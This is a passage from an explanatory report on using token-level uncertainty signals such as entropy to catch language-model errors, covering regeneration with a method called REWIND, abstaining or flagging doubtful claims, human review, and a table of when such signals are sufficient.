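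Even with REWIND, 22.4% of the problems remained unsolved. In about a third of these, the model made a confident error with no obvious entropy spike. In the rest, REWIND detected the instability, but the new attempts also failed. Regeneration may be less useful for facts than for mathematics. If a model has no information about where Elena Marsh was born, another attempt may only replace Leeds with another city.

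### Abstaining or asking a person

A system can also leave out a doubtful claim or mark it as uncertain. In the earlier example with an error rate of 15%, deleting every flagged claim would remove 11 wrong claims and 21 correct ones. As with short questions, the output would contain fewer errors but also less correct information. Marking the flagged claims would keep the correct ones, though readers may start to ignore the marks if most are false alarms.

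People can make better use of a warning if it also shows them the earlier text that the flagged words may contradict. Even the novelists whom Li and colleagues hired missed most planted contradictions, so highlighting "emerald" may not be enough without showing the earlier description of Dorian's blue eyes. Shapiro and colleagues warn that people may treat a low score as proof that an answer is correct. They recommend that people review both flagged and unflagged answers where safety is at stake.

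### Where token signals are enough

The table assumes that the builder has tested the threshold on new prompts.

| Situation | Are token signals enough? | Reason, or what to add |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a short question needs a document search | Yes, if searches are cheap and missed ones do little harm | A false alarm costs one extra search |
| Ordering claims for a checker with limited time | Yes | Flagged claims are wrong more often than the others |
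| Finding false names or dates in a long answer | With support | Search for evidence, or use a probe on the model's activations |
| Choosing where to restart a solution or program | With support | Compare the old and new versions, and run tests where possible |
| Finding contradictions in a long story | With support | Keep a record of established facts |
| Scoring text from a model that hides its probabilities | With support | Use a proxy model, with a threshold set on the proxy's scores |
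| Finding omissions, such as a mystery that the story never resolves | No | There is no wrong token to score |
| Deciding which claims to leave unchecked when an error could cause serious harm | No | Check every claim |
| Certifying that unflagged text is correct | No | Confident errors can have low entropy and high token probability |
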